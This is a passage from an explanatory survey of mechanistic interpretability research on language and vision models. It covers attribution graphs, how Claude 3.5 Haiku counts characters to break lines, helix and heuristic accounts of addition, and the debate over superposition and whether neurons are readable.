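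Another head mostly attends between places. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. The weights fit this pattern too, but many examples from ordinary text do not. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to that position, so the head was again connecting a country with something foreign to it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Nobody could have worked out this connection from the words alone, and the researchers still have no rule that covers all the head's examples about places.

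## Counting, arithmetic and script features in large language models

Attention heads often do several jobs, so it is hard to state one rule for when they are active. Some features in language models are much narrower and track something a program can check, such as the script of a text, the number of characters on a line or the sum of two numbers. Researchers can compare the proposed rule for such a feature with its activation on thousands of inputs, as they did when they tested curve detectors on drawn curves.

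### The Arabic-script feature

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One of the autoencoder's 4,096 learned features is active on Arabic script, which Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use. The script has its own blocks of characters, so a program can estimate how much more likely a string is to occur in Arabic script than in text generally. The researchers used these estimates to test the feature in four ways.

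The first test was specificity. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry is active. That share rises from 25% where the entry is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Most of the weakest activations are on other tokens, though these activations also have the least effect on the output.

The entry did less well on sensitivity, which measures how reliably it is active when Arabic script is present. It is not active on the Arabic prefix for "the", but a different entry is. When the model splits a character into two tokens, the entry is usually active only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, the correlation between the entry's activation and the program's output was 0.74.

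To find the entry's effect on the model's output, Bricken and colleagues multiplied its direction by the weights that lead to the output. This calculation is nearly exact because the model has only one layer. The entry mostly raises the scores of Arabic characters and the fragments that make them up. When they subtracted the entry's contribution, the model predicted Arabic text less well. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts also use.

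Finally, they checked that the dictionary entry was not simply a copy of one neuron. They looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron and found Arabic in only one example in total. The neuron most correlated with the entry responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a very similar entry (correlation 0.91).

These tests cover when the feature is active and how it affects the output, but not how the weights compute the feature. The researchers also chose this example because it was easy to score. Another feature might respond to text about fantasy games, and a program that recognises such text would be much harder to write.

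### Transcoders and attribution graphs

In a deeper model, an entry's effect passes through more MLP layers before it reaches the output. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point but not what the next layer computes from them. A transcoder describes that computation by learning to produce an MLP layer's output from its input, using only a few active entries at a time.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version that works across layers. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the transcoder computes

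a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ),
ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ.

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. The vector a_ℓ lists the activations of that layer's entries, and ŷ_ℓ approximates the output of the layer's MLP. Each entry takes its input from the stream at one layer but can contribute to every later output. One entry can therefore represent the whole chain when the original model strengthens the same signal over seven layers.

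Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. The best replacement for an 18-layer test model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts in a set that excluded the easiest ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million entries, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 22%.

A replacement that is wrong half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add an error term to every layer, equal to whatever the transcoder missed. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling between layers at the values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the effect of one entry on another is a simple product:

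edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t).

The weight adds up all the direct paths from the output of s to the input of t. If s has an activation of 2 and the weight is 0.4, s contributes 0.8 to t. The edges into t add up to its value before the threshold. The entries and edges form an attribution graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the entries and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

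Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a more direct one. When the researchers suppressed the Texas entries and activated entries for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even those successes cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

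The fixed attention patterns account for some of the failures. In the text about Aunt Sally, the graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out the match on "Aunt" that made a head attend there. Kamath and colleagues later added such matches to the graphs. Error terms are another obstacle because they have no incoming edges, so nobody can trace them further back. When scrambled spelling disguised a request for malware, nearly everything active on the scrambled words was an error term. The graphs also omit inactive entries, although an answer may depend on the model suppressing one.

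The error terms guarantee that the two models match exactly on the original prompt, so this match is not evidence that they work alike. Ameisen and colleagues therefore made the same changes to both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Ameisen and colleagues treat a graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since re-implemented the method for open models.

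### Counting the characters in a line

One such graph led to the most detailed account so far of a feature in a commercial language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. The model receives tokens rather than characters and has to infer the width from earlier lines. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42, leaving eight. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

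The researchers wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. For each character count, they averaged the residual stream in an early layer over all tokens where the line had reached that length. The 150 averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten dictionary entries divide up the curve. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider at higher counts. As with the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a few overlapping units cover a continuous quantity.

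The model stores the count along a curve, although a linear probe can also read it very accurately. A curve can keep 150 positions far enough apart using vectors of similar length, while a straight line would need some vectors to be much longer than others. A curve can also be rotated, which matters for comparing the count with the width.

Several attention heads in the first layer estimate the character count together. Near the start of a line, each head attends to the last newline, and after a certain number of tokens it switches to spreading its attention over recent tokens. One head switches after about four tokens. Tokens average about four characters, so while this head attends to the newline, it pushes the estimate towards 4 × 4 = 16 characters. After it switches, it pushes the estimate higher, adjusting for unusually long or short recent tokens. Other heads switch at different points.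 Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

The model stores the width of earlier lines at the newline tokens, on a similar curve. Another group of heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compares the two. Suppose, to simplify, that both curves are circles on which each character takes up 2 degrees. The count i is then at 2i degrees and the width k at 2k degrees. A head that turns the count forward by m characters before comparing it with the width gives the newline the score

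cos(2(k − i − m)°).

This score is highest when exactly m characters remain, whatever the line width. With m = 8, it is 1 at character 42 of a 50-character line and 0.72 at character 20. If the model stored both numbers on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would grow steadily instead of peaking when m characters remain.

One boundary head is not enough to determine how many characters are left, because its output can be nearly the same for different distances. The output of the first head examined did not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17. Two other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of all three outputs gives evenly spaced positions for the number of characters left.

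Later layers hold this number and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions. A plane can then separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. The researchers calculated such a plane from average activations and tested it on real text. Given a random place where the line should break and a random place where it shouldn't, it ranked the first higher 91% of the time. Some errors occur because the model doesn't always know what the next word will be.

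### Testing the line-breaking account

To test whether the model uses the curve, Gurnee and colleagues removed the dimensions that contain it. This substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" example, they then replaced the part of the activation that represents 42 characters with the average for other counts. Changing only the curve's six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Changing the estimate of the remaining characters had the same effect.

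The account also led to a less obvious prediction, that inserting "@@" could disrupt the model's line breaking. Some of the counting heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. When the researchers inserted it into the example without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly. Of the 180 character pairs they tried, most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately from its original 0.79, but a few, mostly pairs common in code, disrupted the prediction badly. Pairs that drew more attention from the heads tended to disrupt it more.

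"The number of characters since the last newline" is a good rule for prose but has exceptions in text that contains code. Gurnee and colleagues also did not work out how the model combines several earlier lines into one estimate of the width, how it allows for uncertainty in its count, or how it handles words of several tokens. Their figures of 0.97 and 91% measure separate steps, so a stricter test would replace the whole mechanism with the proposed formulas and count how many line breaks the model still gets right.

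The researchers needed the dictionary to find the mechanism. They had first tried probes and patching alone, but they were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of position and width. Even after they found the right entries, dozens seemed to be vaguely about newlines until tests on artificial text separated them. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* repeated the set-up with open models and found that automatic labels often miss what such entries do in counting. Larger models were not always better at breaking lines.

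In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves for bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in three open models. They found curves for quantities the model could get from the current token. Quantities that require combining several positions or understanding the text had more complicated representations, or no coherent ones. The line-breaking account may therefore not apply to counting in general.

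### Numbers on a helix

Addition is even easier to check than line lengths, because researchers can test a model on every sum of two whole numbers below 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) did this in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* for three open models with six to eight billion parameters. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the 10,000 sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%.

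They propose that these models represent a number a by nine quantities: a itself, and

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

Each value of T gives a circle that repeats every T numbers. A circle and a steadily rising line together make a helix, so the whole arrangement is called a generalised helix. To add a and b, the model would combine their helices into the helix for a + b, much as small networks do in modular addition.

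Comparing each candidate answer with the position on every circle then gives the answer. The table shows how well different answers to 36 + 59 would match if the four circles had equal weight and the line had none.

| Answer | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 94 or 96 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 85 or 105 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |

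Answers that are off by 10 come much closer to being chosen than answers that are off by 1. This fits GPT-J's mistakes. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark considered whether the model was failing to carry. If so, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, but they were not.

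To test the helix, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in an activation for the right one. The real activation raised the correct answer's score by up to 8.34, and an activation rebuilt from the nine quantities raised it by up to 7.21. A strong baseline, which used the nine directions that capture the most variance in the activations, raised it by up to 6.13.

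They then traced the steps through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the prompt. The MLP layers from 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those from 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. About 1% of the neurons are enough to solve 80% of the test sums when the others are held at their averages. They fitted a formula to each of these neurons, using waves in a, b and a + b. Replacing the neurons' inputs with the values from the formulas preserved roughly 75% of the performance that the real values gave.

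Kantamneni and Tegmark could not work out how the neurons turn the helices for a and b into the one for a + b. The first account of modular addition had the same gap. The evidence is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. Its numbers lie on a helix, but the helix for the sum has less effect on its answers. They suspect that its more complicated MLP layers let it use other methods as well.

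### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about some of the same models. They argue that language models do arithmetic by combining many simple rules, rather than by memorising sums or following a general algorithm. For 226 − 68, one neuron in Llama3-8B is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties, such as an even first number. Each adds a little to the score of 158, and together they give it the highest score.

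The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that matter for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. When they replaced the activations of all other parts with averages, the correct answer's score, measured relative to the highest-scoring answer, stayed at 96% of its original value, after adjusting for what remains when every part is averaged. Within the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough. The researchers then compared the inputs that activate each neuron with the inputs that fit each rule on a list, and assigned the neuron to a rule if the overlap was above 60%. This classified 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation.

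Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on sums that fit the rule from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other sums. The model could still answer many of the affected sums because several other rules also favoured the right number. Its mistakes came from the matching neurons giving the right answer slightly less support in total, even though the sums it got wrong had more of these neurons than the sums it got right.

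The 96% and the 75% for the helix measure different things. Nikankin and colleagues left the real neurons running, so their 96% shows that they found the right parts. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' values with formulas, which is a harder test of whether they had described those parts correctly. The 91% is a share of neurons, and a neuron could count towards it even if it failed to follow its rule on many inputs.

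### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts are largely compatible because they describe different things. The helix describes what a neuron takes in, while a heuristic describes when the neuron is active. For example, a neuron that computes

ReLU(cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10) − 0.7)

takes its input from the circle with T = 10, and is active only if the sum ends in 4, 5 or 6. One could call it part of a trigonometric algorithm or a rule about last digits.

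Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku support this view. For 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues found one path that combines the last digits, 6 and 9, into "the sum ends in 5", while other paths estimate the sum's size, for instance as "about 92". Together the paths give 95. When the researchers suppressed the entries for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the original size estimate. However, suppressing the entries for a final 9 gave 91, not the 92 this explanation suggests.

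The path for the last digit includes an entry that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Such an intermediate step is necessary for a simple reason. Before its threshold, an entry adds a contribution p(a) from the first number to a contribution q(b) from the second, and

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)].

An entry that is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, whose sums are not 5. So no entry can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the two separate numbers. The model has to recognise particular combinations first and then group those with the same sum.

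Ameisen and colleagues regard their entries as more and less precise versions of the helix method, but some entries, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves. The helix therefore seems to describe much of the neurons' input well, while the heuristics include some things it leaves out. Neither account is complete, because the helix account lacks the step that creates the sum and the heuristics don't predict how strongly each neuron responds.

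### Addition since 2025

The 2026 study of months and weekdays by Feucht and colleagues comes closest to these accounts in depth. It traced the answers to ordinary addition and isolated 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that write waves of particular periods to the residual stream. These neurons could narrow the search for the missing step in the model for which the helix evidence had been weakest. But the study covers one model and only questions that involve addition, so other models may work differently.

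The helix and heuristics studies used numbers that fit into a single token, so the models could produce the whole answer at once. Longer numbers span several tokens and require carrying from one part of the answer to the next. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) notes that carries are difficult even for frontier models, and questions whether models rely on the known circuits for addition.

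Large models show signs of representing carries when they add. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) trained probes on models adding three 10- or 12-digit numbers. Both the sum of the digits in a column and an estimate of the carry became readable at about layer 24. The attention layers seem to assemble the carry, and the MLP layers then refine it.

How systematic this process becomes may depend on the model's training. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer, trained only to multiply, that represents the carry on a ring when its training examples have a suitable format. The paper argues that this does not contradict the evidence that large models use heuristics, because their training text did not force them to learn a systematic carry.

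## Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

The usual explanation for why so few features have complete explanations has four steps. A network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Most neurons therefore respond to several unrelated things. Nobody can describe such a neuron briefly, so researchers must first separate the features with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder. Much of the field accepted this argument, but in October 2026 one of the two researchers who had found its best-known example wrote that the pair had misread that example. Each step needs its own evidence, because features can overlap in one part of a network while the neurons in another part stay easy to describe.

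### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Their model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. In the training data, each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared difference between x and x′.

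Suppose that there are five equally important features and that h has only two numbers. The model could give two features perpendicular directions and drop the other three. It could also space all five directions evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, like the corners of a regular pentagon. Each direction then has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more distant directions at 144 degrees, and

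W₁·W₂ = cos 72° ≈ 0.31, W₁·W₃ = cos 144° ≈ −0.81.

If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the five outputs before ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The last four are interference, because those features are inactive. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the only remaining errors are the two values of 0.31.

The table compares the average squared error of the two arrangements when one feature is active, with b = 0 and directions of length 1. The average of x² is 1/3 when x is a random value between 0 and 1, so dropping three features gives an average squared error of 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.20.

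| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Two features kept, three dropped | 0.20 |
| Pentagon without ReLU | 0.50 |
| Pentagon with ReLU | 0.06 |

Without ReLU, the pentagon is the worse choice. Shortening the five directions would help, but only down to 0.20, so a purely linear model gains nothing by storing extra features. The pentagon is much better with ReLU. The trained models reduced the remaining interference with a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small positive values, and compensated with slightly longer directions.

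The pentagon works only if the features are rarely active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, their sum points in the direction of feature 2. The model then outputs 0.62 for feature 2, which is inactive, and only 0.19 for each of the two active features. If all five are equally active, they cancel out. Elhage and colleagues got a regular pentagon when each feature was active 5% of the time. At that rate, exactly one feature is active in 90% of the cases where any are. If each were active half the time, this would fall to 16%.

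They also trained a model with 400 features and 30 dimensions and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature received:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. In the pentagon, this is 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5. The measured fractions clustered at values such as 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5, each of which corresponds to a regular shape. A fraction of 1/2 means that two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and this arrangement was stable over a wide range of sparsity. The changes between shapes are abrupt. When the researchers made one of the pentagon's five features rare enough, the model dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

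This result shows that superposition is possible. But the researchers built the data from independent, sparse features, so they knew in advance that there were more features than dimensions. They were very unsure how much of the result carries over to real networks.

### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Polysemanticity is an observation about neurons, and superposition is one possible cause of it. People often confuse the two, and the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* tries to clear this up.

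Neurons can also mix features because the features are rotated relative to the neurons, even when there are as many neurons as features. Suppose two neurons store two features. When feature A is active, both neurons have the value 1. When feature B is active, the first has the value 1 and the second −1. The first neuron responds equally to A and B, so it looks polysemantic. But half the sum of the two neurons recovers A exactly, and half their difference recovers B, so the features don't interfere with each other.

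Superposition can occur without making any neuron polysemantic if it happens in a transformer's residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features probably overlap in the stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs more compression, and overlap everywhere would create too much noise, which the network would have to use weights to correct. Linsefors also cites parameter decomposition, which found fewer active pieces than neurons in the MLP layers of a small language model. This evidence is indirect because the decomposition only roughly reproduces the model.

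The first step of the argument, that there are more features than neurons, depends on how one counts features. Ten neurons for shapes and ten for colours can represent a hundred combinations, such as "red triangle", without any neuron mixing unrelated concepts. A later neuron can detect a red triangle by adding the activations of the "red" and "triangle" neurons and applying a threshold. Someone who counts each combination as a feature will find a hundred features in twenty neurons and may conclude that the features must overlap. Superposition is necessary only if the network also distinguishes many properties that can't be broken down into simpler ones like these.

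### The car and the dogs

The best-known evidence from a real network was a circuit in InceptionV1 that Olah, Cammarata and colleagues presented in *Zoom In*. A neuron that detects cars feeds into several neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. They thought the network stored the car feature in a combination of these dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. This would work because photographs rarely show a car and a dog in the same place.

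Cammarata rejects this interpretation in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Goodfire, October 2026). If the network were representing the car in a combination of neurons, some later neuron should read that combination, and none does. Cammarata says the group never saw another circuit of this kind, and knows of no other published example.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a journalist's account of the essay, describes what the supposed dog neurons do instead. Tracing and ablation experiments suggest that they detect whether an object faces the camera and looks the same on both sides, as a car seen from the front and a dog looking into the lens both do. The signal then goes to separate circuits for cars and dogs. Feature visualisation had produced pictures of dogs because the training data contain so many of them, and because the method tends to continue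 drawing a dog once it has started.

Cammarata's group also re-examined the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it now appears to detect a V shape. According to 高, a fox's pointed face and jets of water from a fireboat also activate it, while round faces, balls and wheels lower its value. The researchers had changed their visualisation method to stay closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and had looked at what lowers a neuron's value as well as what raises it.

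Each new description is better than the old one because it is a single rule that covers the odd cases. It also makes predictions that anyone can test with drawings, as researchers did for curve detectors. The new descriptions remove two examples of superposition but don't show that there are no others. The cat-and-car neuron had been famous for six years before anyone proposed the V shape, which suggests that concepts often seem unrelated only because nobody has found the relation yet.

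### A readable InceptionV1

Researchers had considered the last layer of InceptionV1 almost hopeless to interpret. Cammarata changed the network's architecture in several ways, similar to changes later designers made to help deep layers learn, and retrained it at the same size on the same data. After this, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata concludes that the original layer was hard to interpret because of faults in the architecture, made worse by weak tools, and not because of superposition.

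Networks of other sizes support this. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things. For example, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while in larger versions different neurons responded to particular cars.

The most extreme test, as 高 describes it, used mixed3b, the layer that contains the curve detectors. Information can't bypass this layer. Cammarata cut it from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the ten detectors for particular angles, and two responded to circles.

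This result is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. Features can share dimensions only if few of them are active at once, and the most closely studied curve detector was active in 11% of cases. If all 480 features were about as common, around 50 would be active together, and ten neurons could not distinguish them. Merging similar features would then be the best option whether or not the superposition account is right. A stricter test would use rare features, such as particular breeds of dog, in a layer with room for only some of them.

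The retrained network also differs from the original InceptionV1, so anyone who wants to explain the original still has to deal with the untidy neurons in its deep layers. Cammarata reports that the original architecture produces such neurons again when it is retrained. Someone who needs an image classifier could choose the readable network instead.

### Branching neurons

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its range step by step during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who looked only at the trained model would list two unrelated triggers and miss the steps that led from one to the other.

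If branching is common, it removes the worst consequence of superposition. Under superposition, almost any features can share a neuron if they are rarely active together, so the combination reveals nothing. Branching gives a reason why particular features share a neuron, but knowing how they came to share it isn't enough to predict when the neuron is active. Nothing about "diy" implies that the neuron must respond to "do it yourself" and not to "home improvement". A complete explanation would need to list the branches, and the list might be long.

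### Counting readable neurons

The essay also covers language models, whose neurons differ from those of InceptionV1. Many current models use a design called SwiGLU, in which a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input:

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x), with SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU, and the first factor acts as a gate. If g·x is −5, the gate is almost zero, and the activation usually is too. If g·x is 3, the gate is about 2.9, and the activation is about 5.7 when u·x is 2 and −5.7 when u·x is −2. The neuron then multiplies its activation a by a fixed vector w and adds the result to the residual stream. Large positive and large negative activations have opposite effects and often occur in different contexts, so researchers describe them separately and call them the neuron's two poles.

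In a preliminary audit of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The figures from 2023 were far lower. In the study that found the Arabic-script feature, a rater gave the median neuron 0 points out of 14. An automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

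This difference comes partly from better tools and newer models, and partly from what counts as one concept. Cammarata says in a footnote that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Some neurons appeared to respond to extra concepts because of errors by the tool. Because it read only the preceding text, it missed that the Titanic neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

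Neuron 359 in InceptionV1 responds to curves at two angles, which can be described as one function or two. Either description works for counting readable neurons, but a complete explanation must include both angles in its rule.

### Tests on one language model

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. One shared expert also processes every token.

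They first tested how many activations the model needs at once. For each token, they kept the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. Removing the weakest 92.2% raised the loss by only 2.9%. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the test kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert unchanged. With the shared expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons.

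A 2.9% rise in loss is small but not negligible. If the original loss is 2.0, it rises to 2.058. On the scaling curve behind Bushnaq's objection to loss percentages, a model trained with about 30% of the original compute would match that loss. The test shows that strong activations account for most of what the neurons do, but not that researchers understand those activations.

Next, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons in a circuit drive each neuron and which later ones it affects, then grouped similar cases into modes. Two texts that look unrelated may belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same causes and effects in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that was much more important than the others. One neuron's main mode, for example, is for Colorado, but it also has a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

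Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write a description of each. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text 95% of the time. It also predicted the neuron's activation at each token. Replacing the real activations with these predictions undid part of the damage caused by ablating the neuron, 73% of the most that the procedure could undo. The test covered only the range of strong activations. New text written from the descriptions also activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

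The 95% result is the least demanding of these, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "references to coffee" would distinguish most passages about coffee from random passages, even for the dictionary entry that is really active on the token "coff". The problem is worse for neurons that are rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage, then out of 1,000 passages the judge will pick about one correctly and 50 wrongly. Passages that nearly fit the description, such as a funeral scene with a coffin, would be a better test.

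Predicting each activation and putting it into the model is much harder, and it is close to the test that Gao recommends. However, the 73% has an unusual baseline, which is the most that the procedure could restore rather than the full increase in loss from ablating a neuron. If ablation raises the loss by 0.012 and the procedure could restore at most 0.010 of that, the predictions restore 0.0073 and leave 0.0047, or 39% of the increase.

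### What neurons write

A neuron can respond to many different inputs and still have one clear effect. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore focused on what neurons output. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The answers are John the Ripper and John, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatically generated description of when the neuron is active, produced by the research lab Transluce in 2024, does not mention the name.

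In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were more spread out, so one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represent concepts related to that fact.

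These findings suggest that researchers overestimated polysemanticity by judging neurons only by their inputs. The John neuron's effect is a single vector with a clear meaning, so it can be explained briefly. A full explanation of what activates the neuron may still be long. The description "active when the next word should be John" leaves out how the weights identify both a question about software and a question about the Bible as such cases. Each may take a different path through the earlier layers.

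Neurons are useful even without this information. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but they steered models about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

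Researchers had begun building circuits from neurons before Cammarata's essay appeared, and inneratom-ai credits Transluce with showing in November 2025 that such circuits can be small and faithful. Transluce used gradients to estimate which MLP neurons affect an answer. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. When a model was asked for the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the step from the city to the state, and changing them changed the answer. Anthropic had trained a transcoder to untangle the network before finding the same step from Dallas to Texas, but Transluce's results show that this is not always necessary, even if it helps.

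### Objections from thresholds, data and combinations

All these results depend on which activations count as strong and on which inputs the researchers use. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may look more selective than they are because of the router. If a router sent an expert only French text, all of that expert's neurons would seem to respond to French. inneratom-ai examined two such models and found that expert neurons respond strongly to only a few distinct tokens, but this holds only among the tokens the router sends them. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with an ordinary clustering method, neurons looked almost as selective. This check has not yet covered the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on what the token is. In the same post, inneratom-ai found that larger models need more neurons per token, though these are a smaller share of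 the total.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that ordinary text is the wrong place to look. People want to understand networks partly in order to predict unexpected behaviour, and a description that works on familiar text may fail elsewhere. The post proposes testing neurons on patterns that a model must learn from its prompt, on nonsense, on strange tokens that disrupt models, on system prompts and on attempts to bypass safety training. A simple standard for success would be whether the description predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

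This matters especially for branching neurons, since a rare branch might never appear in ordinary text. Researchers found that "@@" disrupts line breaking in Claude 3.5 Haiku only because they tested it.

Other researchers doubt that readable neurons tell us much about complex behaviour. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary, reports several reactions to the post. Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' computation. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

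Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, because one can give a fair description of nine out of ten neurons and still be unable to say how a thousand of them produce an answer. There is also evidence that combinations of neurons sometimes work better as units than single neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared neurons in the early image classifier AlexNet with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. The principal components did better on both completeness and interpretability. AlexNet is older than InceptionV1, so Cammarata could again blame the architecture, but supporting that claim would require the same kind of retraining experiment.

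### From a description to an explanation

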